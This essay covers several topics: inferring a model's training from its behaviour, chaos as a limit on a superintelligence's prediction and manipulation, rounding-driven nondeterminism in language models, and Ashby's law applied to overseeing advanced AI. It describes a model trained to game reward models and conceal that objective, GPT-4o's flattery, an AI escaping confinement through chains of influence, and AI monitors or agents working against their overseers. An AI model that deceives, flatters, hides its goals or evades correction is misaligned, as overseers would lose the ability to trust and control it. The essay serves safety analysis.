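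Measuring a network's activity early and late in learning can be enough to identify its learning rule, if the candidate rules predict different changes. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) compares supervised learning with reinforcement learning. Supervised learning there depends on the network's internal estimate of how its activity affects its output, and errors in the estimate push learning in a slightly wrong direction. Reinforcement learning needs no such estimate. The method takes the change in average activity from early to late trials and checks which rule's predicted change correlates better with it. In simulations with a simple network, the method identified the right rule whenever the estimate was sufficiently inaccurate. If the estimate were perfect, the two rules would predict much the same change.

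Behaviour alone can reveal something about the learning rule if the investigator observes every step of learning. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues did this with mice and rats in *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making* (2020). The mice learned to report which side of a screen showed a pattern. The researchers used the sequence of choices to estimate how each mouse's strategy changed from trial to trial, and how much of that change a given rule could explain. REINFORCE, a standard rule that makes rewarded choices more likely, accounted for about 30% of the change. A version that compared each reward with a baseline accounted for 92%. The mice may still have been using a rule the researchers did not test.

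Hunter and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and supervised learning also have different side effects on a language model's other traits. A finished model's behaviour may therefore provide some evidence of which method was used, although their study used the pattern to make forecasts rather than to identify the training.

People who watch a machine learn tend to explain what they see in human terms. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people as they watched a simple reinforcement learner cross a frozen lake in a video game. They then showed 34 other people videos of two simulated robots, one cleaning a room and the other pushing a box of medicine across a table. The robots used different reinforcement learning algorithms, and the videos covered the early, middle and late stages of learning.

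The 34 observers judged the robots' progress well, recognising that the cleaning robot was ahead at first and the other robot was ahead later. Their explanations were mostly about the robots' goals, knowledge, decisions and ways of learning. Many described trial and error or learning from feedback, which is broadly right, but others thought the robots reasoned or divided the room into quadrants. In the interviews, one person thought the learner wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety.

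Only eight of the 34 observers' 1,105 statements explicitly mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning, even though everyone had read an introduction to the subject. This suggests that people who watch a machine learn do not naturally think in terms of learning rules. Because the machine's goals are ambiguous in the way Armstrong and Mindermann describe, people can easily attribute a human motive to it instead. The observers might still have identified the algorithm if Hilpert and colleagues had asked them to choose between algorithms.

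### Which part of the training caused a behaviour

A developer who knows the teacher and the learning rule may still not know why a model behaves in a particular way. The cause could be a few documents among millions, one reward among several, or a combination of changes that would have been harmless on their own.

Researchers at Anthropic set up a contest to see whether investigators could solve such a problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), one group trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users would not want it. A reward model is a program that scores answers during reinforcement learning. The group first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it began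 exploiting others that appeared only in the documents. They also trained it not to reveal its objective.

Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, trying to provoke revealing answers, and examining the model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, the tool OpenAI used to find the "toxic persona". The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

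This pattern suggests that access mattered, though the one team without access could also have failed for other reasons. The task may also have been easier than a real investigation. The training documents described the biases openly, so a team could find the explanation by searching the data, but no one writes such documents about a habit that arises by accident.

In this case, outputs alone could reveal the model's objective. The researchers found that the model would disclose it if they had the model write the user's side of a conversation. They had trained it to keep the secret only when it spoke as the assistant. Someone with suitable access to the prompt format might have discovered this, but only if they thought to try it.

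OpenAI had to trace a change in behaviour back to training after an update released on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

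Users could see the flattery, but they could not have inferred from it that OpenAI had added a new reward, because flattery is so common in language models. OpenAI could compare the update with the previous version and had a list of the differences, yet it still described its explanation as a belief. Retraining the model without the new reward would have tested that explanation more directly, but the company's account does not mention doing so.

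OpenAI had also missed the problem before release. Its standard tests and small trials with users had gone well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test specifically for flattery. It could explain the behaviour only after it knew what to look for.

### Access beyond the outputs

Nearly all of these investigators had something besides an ordinary set of answers from the finished model:

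| Question | What the successful investigators also had |
|---|---|
| Which model was the teacher? | Token probabilities from the suspect and an earlier version, and the candidates' full reasoning |
| Did the suspect learn from watermarked text? | The secret key and the ability to generate text with it |
| Which learning rule did an artificial network use? | Weights or activity throughout training, and example networks for each rule |
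| Which learning rule did an animal use? | Every choice during learning, and the rewards |
| What was the hidden objective? | Weights and training data |
| Why did GPT-4o become more flattering? | A list of the changes in the update |

The watermark test needs only text from the suspect model, less than any other test, because the teacher's owner added the watermark beforehand. For models that are already public and carry no watermark, an earlier checkpoint may be the most useful thing a developer could release. Outsiders could use it to measure what changed during later training without seeing the training data, although they would still need a list of possible causes to compare.

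## The pinball calculation and the argument from chaos

Even complete knowledge of a system's rules may not be enough to predict what it will do. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, demonstrated this with a simplified game of pinball. He and a colleague argued that even an extremely intelligent machine would face such limits. Their argument is about what an AI can predict, which is a different question from whether anyone can predict the AI.

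### Twelve bounces

Heninger's table is flat and frictionless, with three round disks at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The ball moves at a constant speed and bounces off the disks perfectly, so simple geometry determines its path. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose two balls travel side by side towards a disk of radius R. The first ball's line of travel passes a distance b from the disk's centre, and the second ball's line passes a tiny distance db further out. If the first ball strikes the disk at an angle θ from head-on, then

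b = R sin θ, and so db = R cos θ · dθ

where dθ is the difference between the two balls' angles. A ball leaves a disk at the same angle at which it arrived, so its outgoing path makes an angle of 2θ with its incoming path. A ball that hits head-on, with θ = 0, goes straight back the way it came. Because the two balls' values of θ differ by dθ, they leave with an angle of 2dθ between their paths. After travelling the distance L to the next disk, they are about 2L · dθ apart. Substituting for dθ gives

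new gap = 2L / (R cos θ) · db ≥ (2L / R) · db

because cos θ is never greater than 1. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the gap grows at least fivefold with each bounce, and by at least 5^N after N bounces.

An initial error of 10^-10 metres, about the diameter of an atom, grows to 0.5 cm after 11 bounces and 2.4 cm after 12. By then the error is larger than the disk's radius, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of a disk might miss the disk. Twelve bounces is a generous estimate, because off-centre collisions spread the paths faster and Heninger assumed the player knew the ball's initial velocity exactly.

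### The prediction horizon

The prediction horizon is the number of bounces before the forecast becomes useless. If ε is the initial error and D is the largest error the forecaster can accept, the forecast fails when ε · 5^N = D. Solving for N gives

N = ln(D / ε) / ln 5

The Lyapunov exponent here is ln 5, or about 1.61 per bounce. With D = 2 cm, the horizon depends on the initial error as follows:

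| Initial error | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 bounces |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 bounces |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 bounces |
| 0.1 nanometres, about one atom | 11.9 bounces |

Measuring ten times more precisely always adds ln 10 / ln 5, or about 1.4 bounces. Going from a millimetre to the width of an atom makes the measurement ten million times more precise but adds only ten bounces.

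Heninger argues that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes it impossible for anyone to do better than atomic precision, because the more exactly a ball's position is fixed, the less exact its velocity can be. The limit is actually much finer for something as heavy as a pinball. A rough calculation for an 80-gram ball puts it near 10^-17 metres, about ten million times finer than an atom. Even that precision would allow a forecast of only about 22 bounces, and vibrations and roughness in the ball and disks would probably spoil it much sooner.

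### Why more intelligence does not help

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) apply the same reasoning to any intelligence, even one with unlimited thinking power, as long as it has to obey the laws of physics. In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intellect that could calculate the entire future from the exact present. Heninger and Johnson reply that nobody ever knows the present exactly, and that in a chaotic system, approximate knowledge of the present gives an approximate future only for a short time. More thinking can't remove the errors, because they come from the finite precision of instruments, outside forces that disturb the system, and heat and quantum effects at the smallest scales.

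Their main real-world example is the weather. Simulations of the atmosphere are useful for forecasting several days ahead, but beyond about ten days they do worse than a guess based on local climate records.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses three games to show where greater intelligence would help. Almost everyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a machine cannot do better. In chess, people play well below the best possible standard, and the best computers have beaten the best humans since 1997. In pinball, neither people nor machines can plan more than a few bounces ahead.

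Chaos therefore counts against stories in which an AI controls the world through a long chain of tiny influences. In one such story, a confined AI says something that slightly changes its operator's tone in the next conversation, and the consequences eventually allow the AI to take over. Some link in the chain would almost certainly depend on details the AI could not predict.

### Chaos in human brains

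If human brains are chaotic, a superintelligence might also find it harder to manipulate people. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects evidence at several scales, much of it from a 2003 review by Korn and Faure:

| Scale | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Single neurons | Equations based on the squid's giant nerve fibre allow steady, periodic or chaotic activity, and experiments show similar behaviour |
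| Small networks | Connected neurons from guinea pigs were clearly chaotic, with uncertainty doubling about every 5 to 10 milliseconds |
| Sense organs | Activity in the retina and the smell centre can switch between periodic and chaotic |
| Whole brain | Recordings are clearly chaotic during epileptic seizures, but researchers disagree about normal activity |

Experiments on the retina show the switch especially clearly. When a light flashes fewer than 9 times a second, the retina responds the same way to every flash. Above 9 flashes a second, the response repeats only every second flash, and above 12 only every fourth. Above 15, it becomes chaotic. The change can also go the other way. Activity in a rabbit's smell centre is normally chaotic but becomes periodic when the rabbit detects a familiar smell.

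During a seizure, uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. If ordinary thought were equally chaotic, measuring the brain ten times more precisely would extend a forecast of its exact activity by only 1 to 1.7 seconds.

That condition is not well established, because most of the evidence comes from neurons, sense organs and seizures rather than from people making decisions. Chaotic activity in some neurons may also have no effect on a decision. For example, most people give the same answer each time they are asked their name, whatever the exact pattern of firing in their brains.

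AI Impacts rejects the strong claim that all human behaviour is unpredictable and calls its answer "less clear than we had hoped". Behaviour would be unpredictable even in principle only if chaos amplified uncertainty all the way from atoms to actions. If the fluctuations average out at some scale in between, the remaining uncertainty comes from outside the brain, and a manipulator might be able to control it. AI Impacts thinks amplification all the way from atoms to actions is likely in at least some parts of the brain, in some circumstances, but has no direct demonstration of it.

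### Plans that avoid unpredictable details

A capable planner can choose plans that do not depend on unpredictable details. Heninger describes how expert pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that score well and return it to the flippers, which keeps it away from the chaotic parts of the table. A farmer can likewise build a reservoir without knowing when the next drought will come.

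Frequent corrections also help. A player who could measure the ball's position to within 0.1 mm and nudge it back on course after every bounce could keep it in play far beyond 12 bounces, because the error would grow to only roughly 0.5 mm before each correction. AI Impacts accepts that chaotic systems can be controlled if the controller can act on the relevant source of uncertainty faster than the errors grow.

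Chaos also limits people, so an AI could face the same limits and still outperform them. If chaos made successful planning impossible, people could not have travelled to the Moon. Anyone arguing that no AI could do much better than people would have to show that people have already found most of the world's predictable patterns, and continuing scientific progress makes that hard to believe.

AI Impacts also discusses a more moderate argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who claim that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people assisted by narrow AI systems could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts considers this unlikely, because intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic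 conditions and people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

The same reply applies to manipulation. Chaos may prevent an AI from simulating a particular person's brain to test which words would work, but human fraudsters succeed without doing this. AI Impacts suggests that the limit on persuasion may still be fairly low. It proposes checking this against the most effective brainwashing people have achieved, but had not yet done so.

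### Predicting the AI itself

Limits on how well an AI can predict the world are separate from limits on how well people can predict the AI. A thermostat cannot forecast the weather, but its owner can easily predict what the thermostat will do. A program could calculate eclipses centuries ahead and still choose its greeting at random. The two limits are connected when an AI reacts to a chaotic environment. To predict every trade that a stock-trading program will make, a forecaster would also have to predict the market.

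A language model also differs from a pinball in that its state is digital, so there is no atomic-scale error in where it starts. Someone with the same weights, prompt, arithmetic and random choices can repeat a run exactly. Training can amplify a small change to one weight, but that affects which model the developer gets. Once the weights are fixed, replies can still diverge because of differences in the arithmetic.

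### How rounding changes a reply

In greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, a language model always outputs the next token it assigns the highest probability, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply.

In practice it often does not, because computers round their numbers, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

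Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies server load as the main reason online models give different replies to the same prompt. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the server adds numbers. Users cannot see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them. In a test reported in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, 1,000 identical requests to a model with 235 billion weights produced 80 different replies, all with the same first 102 tokens.

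A tiny rounding difference can change which token a model chooses when two tokens have almost equal scores. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one run that gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two runs chose different words, and each then continued from a different text.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation in the length of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to competition mathematics problems averaged about 9,000 tokens. With the more precise 32-bit format, the standard deviation was zero.

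Changing the number format can change the reply. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format that rounds more finely. Depending on the model and the task, between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different replies. For most models, the median first difference came between 34 and 50 tokens into the reply.

Du and colleagues also found that whether replies split depended on the gap between the scores of the two leading tokens. Rounding errors built up inside the model whether or not the replies split, and their size did not distinguish the two groups. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, produced different replies to 59 of 100 mathematics prompts. In 30 of those 59, the two leading tokens were exactly tied in BF16 where the replies split.

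Engineers can remove much of this variation. Thinking Machines explains how to make a server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that systems built this way produced identical outputs across repeated runs. No comparable fix exists for the atomic-scale uncertainty in a pinball's position.

### How closely this resembles chaos

The divergence looks somewhat different from the pinball's. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, made tiny changes to the numbers representing a prompt and followed pairs of runs in a small reasoning model. In about 90% of pairs, both runs at first chose the same tokens and differed only in the model's internal activity, where the difference sometimes shrank. Then one token changed, and the two runs separated quickly.

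Because the separation came in jumps, Jaca and colleagues could not reliably estimate a Lyapunov exponent. They instead counted the tokens before the first difference, which is roughly equivalent to a prediction horizon. They also limited how much of the preceding text the model could use. With some intermediate limits, the altered prompt fell outside that range before any generated token had changed, and the runs never separated.

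In ideal pinball, every error grows, however small, but some small changes to a model's input disappear completely. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) changed a model's input in extremely small steps. Most steps had no effect on the model's final internal state because rounding erased them, but a few caused sudden jumps.

Classical chaos is easier to find in a modified language model. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) studies a loop in which the model receives a probability-weighted average of possible tokens instead of a single chosen token. This loop can be chaotic, with a positive Lyapunov exponent, but the paper proves that nearby states draw together at high enough temperatures, which spread probability more evenly across tokens.

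### Predictable averages

A forecaster may be able to predict a chaotic system's averages without being able to predict its path. A standard example starts with a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it using the rule

x → 4x(1 − x)

The difference between two nearby starting values doubles on average at each step. If they start a millionth apart, the two sequences have little in common after about 20 steps. Yet for almost every starting value, the sequence spends one-third of its steps below 0.25 in the long run. The sequence soon loses nearly all trace of where it started, so its long-run average does not depend on the small differences in starting value that make its path unpredictable.

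This is why climate records remain useful when weather forecasts fail. Nobody can forecast the temperature in London on a particular day next January, but January will almost certainly be colder on average than July. The season and location have a lasting influence on the average, while today's exact pattern of winds does not.

Du and colleagues found a similar contrast in language models. On 100 school mathematics problems, changing the number format from BF16 to FP16 altered whether Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct got the right answer on 19. Nine were correct only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so its score changed only from 27% to 28%. On a programming test, the model wrote the same text for 26.2% of problems, but its programs had the same result, pass or fail, on 97.6%.

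An average over few questions can still be unstable. In Yuan and colleagues' BF16 experiments, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on AIME'24, which has 30 problems, and 1.04 points on MATH500, which has 500. If every answer were an independent coin flip, the standard deviations would be about 9.1 and 2.2 points. The large variation on AIME'24 may therefore come mainly from the small number of problems. *Stochastic CHAOS* also cites reports of double-digit swings in accuracy across repeated runs at temperature zero, so developers should measure how stable an average is.

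Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of chaos in which even the statistics are unpredictable. In non-stationary chaos, the averages change unpredictably over time. In multistable chaos, the system can settle into different patterns of behaviour depending on how it starts. For example, a pinball table might have two closed halves with different scoring rates. A tiny difference at launch could determine which half the ball enters, so the long-run score would be as hard to predict as the launch.

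### When the argument would apply to honesty

The experiments on rounding do not show that a model's honesty is unpredictable. Two replies can have different wording and be equally honest, just as two different programs can pass the same tests. To apply the argument from chaos to honesty, someone would have to show both that tiny differences change whether a reply is honest and that the rate of dishonesty is unpredictable.

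Suppose a model lies in 1% of its replies, and small rounding errors determine which ones. Nobody could predict whether a particular reply will be a lie. But if the lies are independent, their rate is still predictable, and about 95% of batches of 10,000 replies will contain between 80 and 120 lies.

Suppose a tiny difference at the start makes the model lie throughout 1% of conversations and never in the others. This case is multistable because the rate of lying within a conversation is either 0% or 100%. A developer who tested thousands of conversations could still estimate that 1% of them will go wrong. The share would become unpredictable only if it changed for no identifiable reason, for example from 1% one month to 20% the next with the same model and the same kinds of conversation. A change in the users or their requests would be an ordinary shift to new inputs, not evidence of chaos.

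A researcher could test for this by running the same situations thousands of times with slightly different arithmetic and comparing the rate of dishonesty between large batches. Chaos could explain a difference larger than random sampling would produce. The test should include long tasks, where an early lie can affect many later steps.

Being able to predict a rate may still not be enough for some purposes. A company running millions of short conversations can plan around a 1% rate of dishonesty. But a company that gives a single agent control of an important project for a year could know that 1% of such agents would deceive it and still not know whether its own agent would.

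## Ashby's law of requisite variety and the overseer of an AI

A company that cannot predict whether its agent will deceive it may still be able to stop the agent in time or repair the damage. That depends partly on how many different responses the company has. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control and communication in animals and machines, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved a lower limit on the number of responses a regulator needs. He called the limit the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinguishable states or actions. Several writers have since used it to argue that people cannot control an advanced AI.

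### Disturbances, responses and outcomes

Ashby describes regulation as a game between two players, D (the disturbance) and R (the regulator). D picks a row of a table. R sees which row and picks a column, and the entry where the two meet is the outcome. In a heating system, the disturbance is the weather, the response is the heater's setting, and the outcome is the room's temperature.

Some tables make R's task easy. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler has whisky, gin and sherry, and expects one of three guests. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. Sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs B, so the butler needs only those two drinks to serve whichever guest arrives.

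To find a general limit, Ashby sets such easy cases aside and considers only tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice. If R always gives the same response, different disturbances then always lead to different outcomes. Here is an invented table with eight disturbances and two responses:

| Disturbance | Outcome with response 1 | Outcome with response 2 | R's best choice | Result |
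|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | e | 1 | a |
| 2 | b | f | 1 | b |
| 3 | c | g | 1 | c |
| 4 | d | h | 1 | d |
| 5 | e | a | 2 | a |
| 6 | f | b | 2 | b |
| 7 | g | c | 2 | c |
| 8 | h | d | 2 | d |

If R always gave response 1, all eight outcomes would occur. R cuts the number to four by switching to response 2 for the last four disturbances.

No strategy can do better. Each outcome appears at most once in each column, so response 1 can turn only one disturbance into outcome a, and so can response 2. At most two disturbances can therefore end in the same outcome, and eight disturbances need at least four outcomes. With r disturbances and c responses, the same reasoning gives

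number of outcomes ≥ r / c

To hold the outcome at a single value against eight disturbances, R needs at least eight responses.

Having that many responses does not guarantee success. Ashby's example has nine disturbances and three responses, so the lower bound is three outcomes. But one disturbance leads to the same outcome whatever R does, and another leads only to outcomes that no other disturbance can produce. With that table, R cannot reduce the number of outcomes below five.

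Ashby usually measures variety as a logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction:

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

V_O, V_D and V_R are the varieties of the outcomes, disturbances and responses. Measured in bits (logarithms to base 2), eight disturbances have a variety of 3 and two responses a variety of 1, so at least 2 bits of variety, or four outcomes, remain. Ashby wrote that only "variety can destroy variety", and doubling the number of responses removes at most one more bit from the outcomes' variety.

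He then relaxes the condition. If each response lets up to k disturbances lead to the same outcome, the bound becomes

V_O ≥ V_D − log k − V_R

With k = 2, two responses could reduce eight disturbances to two outcomes. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this kind of passive reduction "buffering". Thick walls, for example, even out a room's temperature before the heater responds.

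Counting treats a daily disturbance and a once-a-century one alike, so Ashby also proves a version that uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that takes probabilities into account:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H_D(R) − H(R)

H(E), H(D) and H(R) are the entropies of the outcomes, disturbances and responses, and H_D(R) is the uncertainty about R's response once the disturbance is known. H_D(R) is zero if R always responds to a given disturbance in the same way, so responding at random only raises the minimum. Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022) apply the entropy version to AI in *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* and add that the minimum can never fall below zero.

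An overseer who can tolerate rare failures may need far fewer responses than one who has to prevent them all, when some disturbances are much more common than others. Suppose disturbance 1 in the table occurs 93% of the time and the other seven 1% each. R's two responses then produce outcome a 94% of the time.

### What the regulator can find out

A large choice of responses is useless to a regulator that cannot tell which one is needed. Ashby therefore also states the law in terms of communication, saying that a regulator can remove no more variety than it can carry as a channel of information. In another exercise, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers report to him, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at 2 bits per letter. He receives 576,000 bits a day, while the enemy's manoeuvres have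 a variety of ten million, so he cannot fully counter them however many orders he can give.

How well a regulator works also depends on when it gets its information. A thermostat responds only after the temperature has changed. If it kept the temperature perfectly constant, it would get no information about the disturbances it had to correct, so a regulator of this kind can never be perfect. It can still be very useful, because it can use small errors to prevent large ones. Similarly, a developer who learns about an AI's failures only from users' complaints can respond only after some failures have already affected users.

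Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, contrast this with regulation that responds to the cause. When icy air blows past a cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold and its body produces more heat before its blood cools. This kind of regulation can in principle be perfect. The equivalent for an AI would be a monitor that detects a harmful plan before the system acts on it.

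### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's main question was whether a regulator needs a model of the system it regulates. They count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. Their theorem states that the simplest regulator to achieve this minimum chooses its response as a function of the system's state:

R = h(S)

S is the state of the system, R is the response, and h is a rule that assigns one response to each state. The proof has four steps:

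1. Suppose that, in some state, an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes.
2. It could give the response that leads to the more common outcome more often. If there were only two outcomes, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, a shift to 70% and 30% would lower the entropy from 0.97 to 0.88 bits.
3. The regulator was therefore not optimal after all. In any given state, every response that an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same outcome.
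4. Keeping one of these responses and dropping the rest leaves the outcomes unchanged. The result is a single response for each state, which is the rule h.

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because h maps each of the system's states to a response by the regulator. They acknowledge that regulators that are not models may be just as successful, but regard them as unnecessarily complex.

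The theorem is much weaker than the paper's title. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) writes that the title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. A regulator that copied the system's state as its response would count as a model, however complex the system. So would one that gave the same response in every state, if that were optimal. The proof also assumes that the regulator can observe the system's state perfectly. A regulator that always caused the same disaster would produce outcomes with zero entropy, so low entropy doesn't guarantee a good result.

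Wentworth's repair starts by replacing low entropy with high expected utility, the average value of the outcomes. His regulator receives information in two rounds. After the first, it decides what to keep in memory. The second reveals more, including which decision it faces. He proves that its memory must be equivalent to the probabilities that Bayes' rule would assign to the system's possible states after the first round, provided that four conditions hold:

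- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- It has to remember the first round of information until it decides.
- It stores as little information as it can.
- The later decisions are varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different choices in at least one of them.

A regulator needs a detailed model only if it has to be ready for many different decisions. For example, a nurse at the end of a shift might write the shortest possible note for a colleague. If the colleague might face any decision about the patient, the note has to include everything the nurse has learned that bears on the patient's condition. A "yes" or "no" is enough if the colleague only has to decide whether to call a doctor.

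Later work has extended the theorem in other directions. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) covers systems whose outcomes are partly random. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues observe that many simple artificial agents perform tasks with no apparent model inside them. They show that an observer can nevertheless interpret any agent that succeeds at regulation as having a model. The result concerns how an observer can describe the agent, so it does not imply that the agent contains a separate part that serves as its model.

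### The argument that people cannot control an advanced AI

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects impossibility results from many fields to argue that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Some of these results concern undecidability and do not depend on Ashby's work. Yampolskiy also draws on cybernetics. Conant and Ashby showed that controlling a system requires a model of it, and Yampolskiy argues that people cannot model a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. He also argues that a superintelligence would need enormous variety to act safely in the open world, and that nobody could limit what it might do without removing the variety it needs.

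Writers on AI safety forums have made a related argument about speed. They imagine a completely honest AI that asks a team of people for guidance whenever it is unsure. As the system grows, it raises more distinct questions, but the team cannot think any faster, so the people eventually lose control even though the AI is cooperating. The writers allow that this might not happen if the number of important decisions stays constant, or if people have to explain what they want only once.

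The common core of these arguments is:

1. An advanced AI can go wrong in more ways than people have responses.
2. By Ashby's law, people will be unable to correct some of these failures.
3. People therefore cannot control the AI.

The second step follows only if the failures call for different responses, and many do not. For example, OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra protected the public from both the model's deceptiveness and its tendency to exceed its authority. Shutting a system down can be the right response to thousands of different faults. In Ashby's table, the column for "shut down" would contain the same safe outcome in many rows, and his condition rules out such repetition.

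Shutdown works only if the overseer notices the problem in time and the system cannot prevent the shutdown. It also becomes less useful as people come to depend on the system. Switching off an AI that runs a power grid, for example, might cause different kinds of harm at different hours, and the overseer would then need a wider range of responses.

Ashby's law counts only differences that require different responses. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) describes it more loosely, as requiring a controller to have as much variety as whatever it controls, which makes the argument look stronger than it is. On that version, the butler would need three drinks. A language model can write a vast number of different replies, but if blocking is an acceptable way to deal with every harmful one, a filter needs only two responses, to pass a reply or block it, though it still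 has the harder task of recognising which replies are harmful.

The law also concerns regulation rather than prediction, because R chooses after D has moved. Nobody can predict which appliance in a house will develop a fault, but a fuse can cut the current when one does. Conversely, an astronomer might predict an asteroid's impact to the minute and have no way to deflect it. An AI could similarly be controllable without being predictable, or the reverse.

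### Changing the balance of variety

People can also reduce the variety of the system they are trying to control. In *Special Operations Forces*, a study of military organisation, Norman and Bar-Yam (2016) note that N independent parts with two states each have 2^N combined states, and that any constraint linking the parts lowers this number. Ten independent switches have 1,024 combined settings, but only 32 if they are wired in five pairs whose switches move together. Denying an AI agent access to email or payments similarly removes every failure that involves sending an email or making a payment.

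*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between variety and alignment, meaning how well a subordinate's goals fit those of the larger organisation. A delivery company that gives its drivers strict rules can keep their work in line with its plans, but the drivers become less able to deal with unexpected problems. Yampolskiy's second claim is an extreme version of this trade-off, in which no constraint can make a superintelligence safe and still leave it able to cope with the world. That would be true only if the variety it needs for useful work could not be separated from the variety that makes it dangerous. An AI that designs medicines has to consider a vast number of molecules, but it does not need to be able to transfer money. The two kinds of variety would be much harder to separate in an agent meant to do any job a person can do.

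Overseers can also add to their variety by using tools and other people. Ashby's discussion of dictators seems to count against this. He wrote that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power", although he added that only the future could test the claim. But Ashby distinguishes control from regulation, where a controller chooses the target and a regulator deals with the disturbances. If the regulator is perfect, the controller can get any outcome the table allows by naming it. A taxi passenger, for example, names a destination and leaves the traffic to the driver.

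People could similarly choose the goals and leave the detailed supervision to AI monitors, which can process far more information than a human team. Variety would then be much less of an obstacle. But Ashby assumes that the regulator obeys the controller, and it is uncertain whether AI monitors would. His law concerns only the number of responses available, and an AI monitor could have enough responses but use them for purposes other than the goals people chose.

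Chin and colleagues make a related distinction between intrinsic variety, what a system can do, and effective variety, what it will do. A powerful heater set never to run above half power can't use its full power in a blizzard. Similarly, an AI company might be able to withdraw a model within minutes, but if its managers would never do so during a product launch, the company lacks that response when it may matter most. Variety also depends on speed, and Chin and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year, which is too rarely to control it.

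The distinction also affects the first step of the argument, which counts the failures an AI is capable of. An overseer has to deal only with the failures that occur, and these may be far fewer. Even imperfect forecasts of how often a model will show a harmful trait are useful here. However, if an AI were looking for a failure that its overseers could not correct, an otherwise unlikely failure could become the most likely one. The overseers would then have to prepare for everything the AI could do.

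Even the right number of responses may not be enough if they work at the wrong scale. Norman and Bar-Yam compare muscles, which make many fibres act together, with the immune system, whose cells act largely independently. Muscles can catch a baseball but cannot remove a bacterium, and the immune system can do the reverse. In an organisation with a fixed number of parts, those that act together to produce one large effect are not free to respond to local problems. Withdrawing a model is a large-scale response and would be a clumsy way to correct one bad reply among millions. A reviewer who corrects single replies would be equally ill-suited to stopping a thousand agents working together.

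*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026), a report on legal evidence about AI agents, applies Ashby's law more cautiously. Janssen argues that an occasional audit cannot oversee such agents by itself, because it acts once while the agents keep choosing new courses of action. He calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". The broader argument about advanced AI is also an application rather than a proof. A proof would need a table of possible failures, available responses and their outcomes, which neither Yampolskiy nor the forum writers provide.

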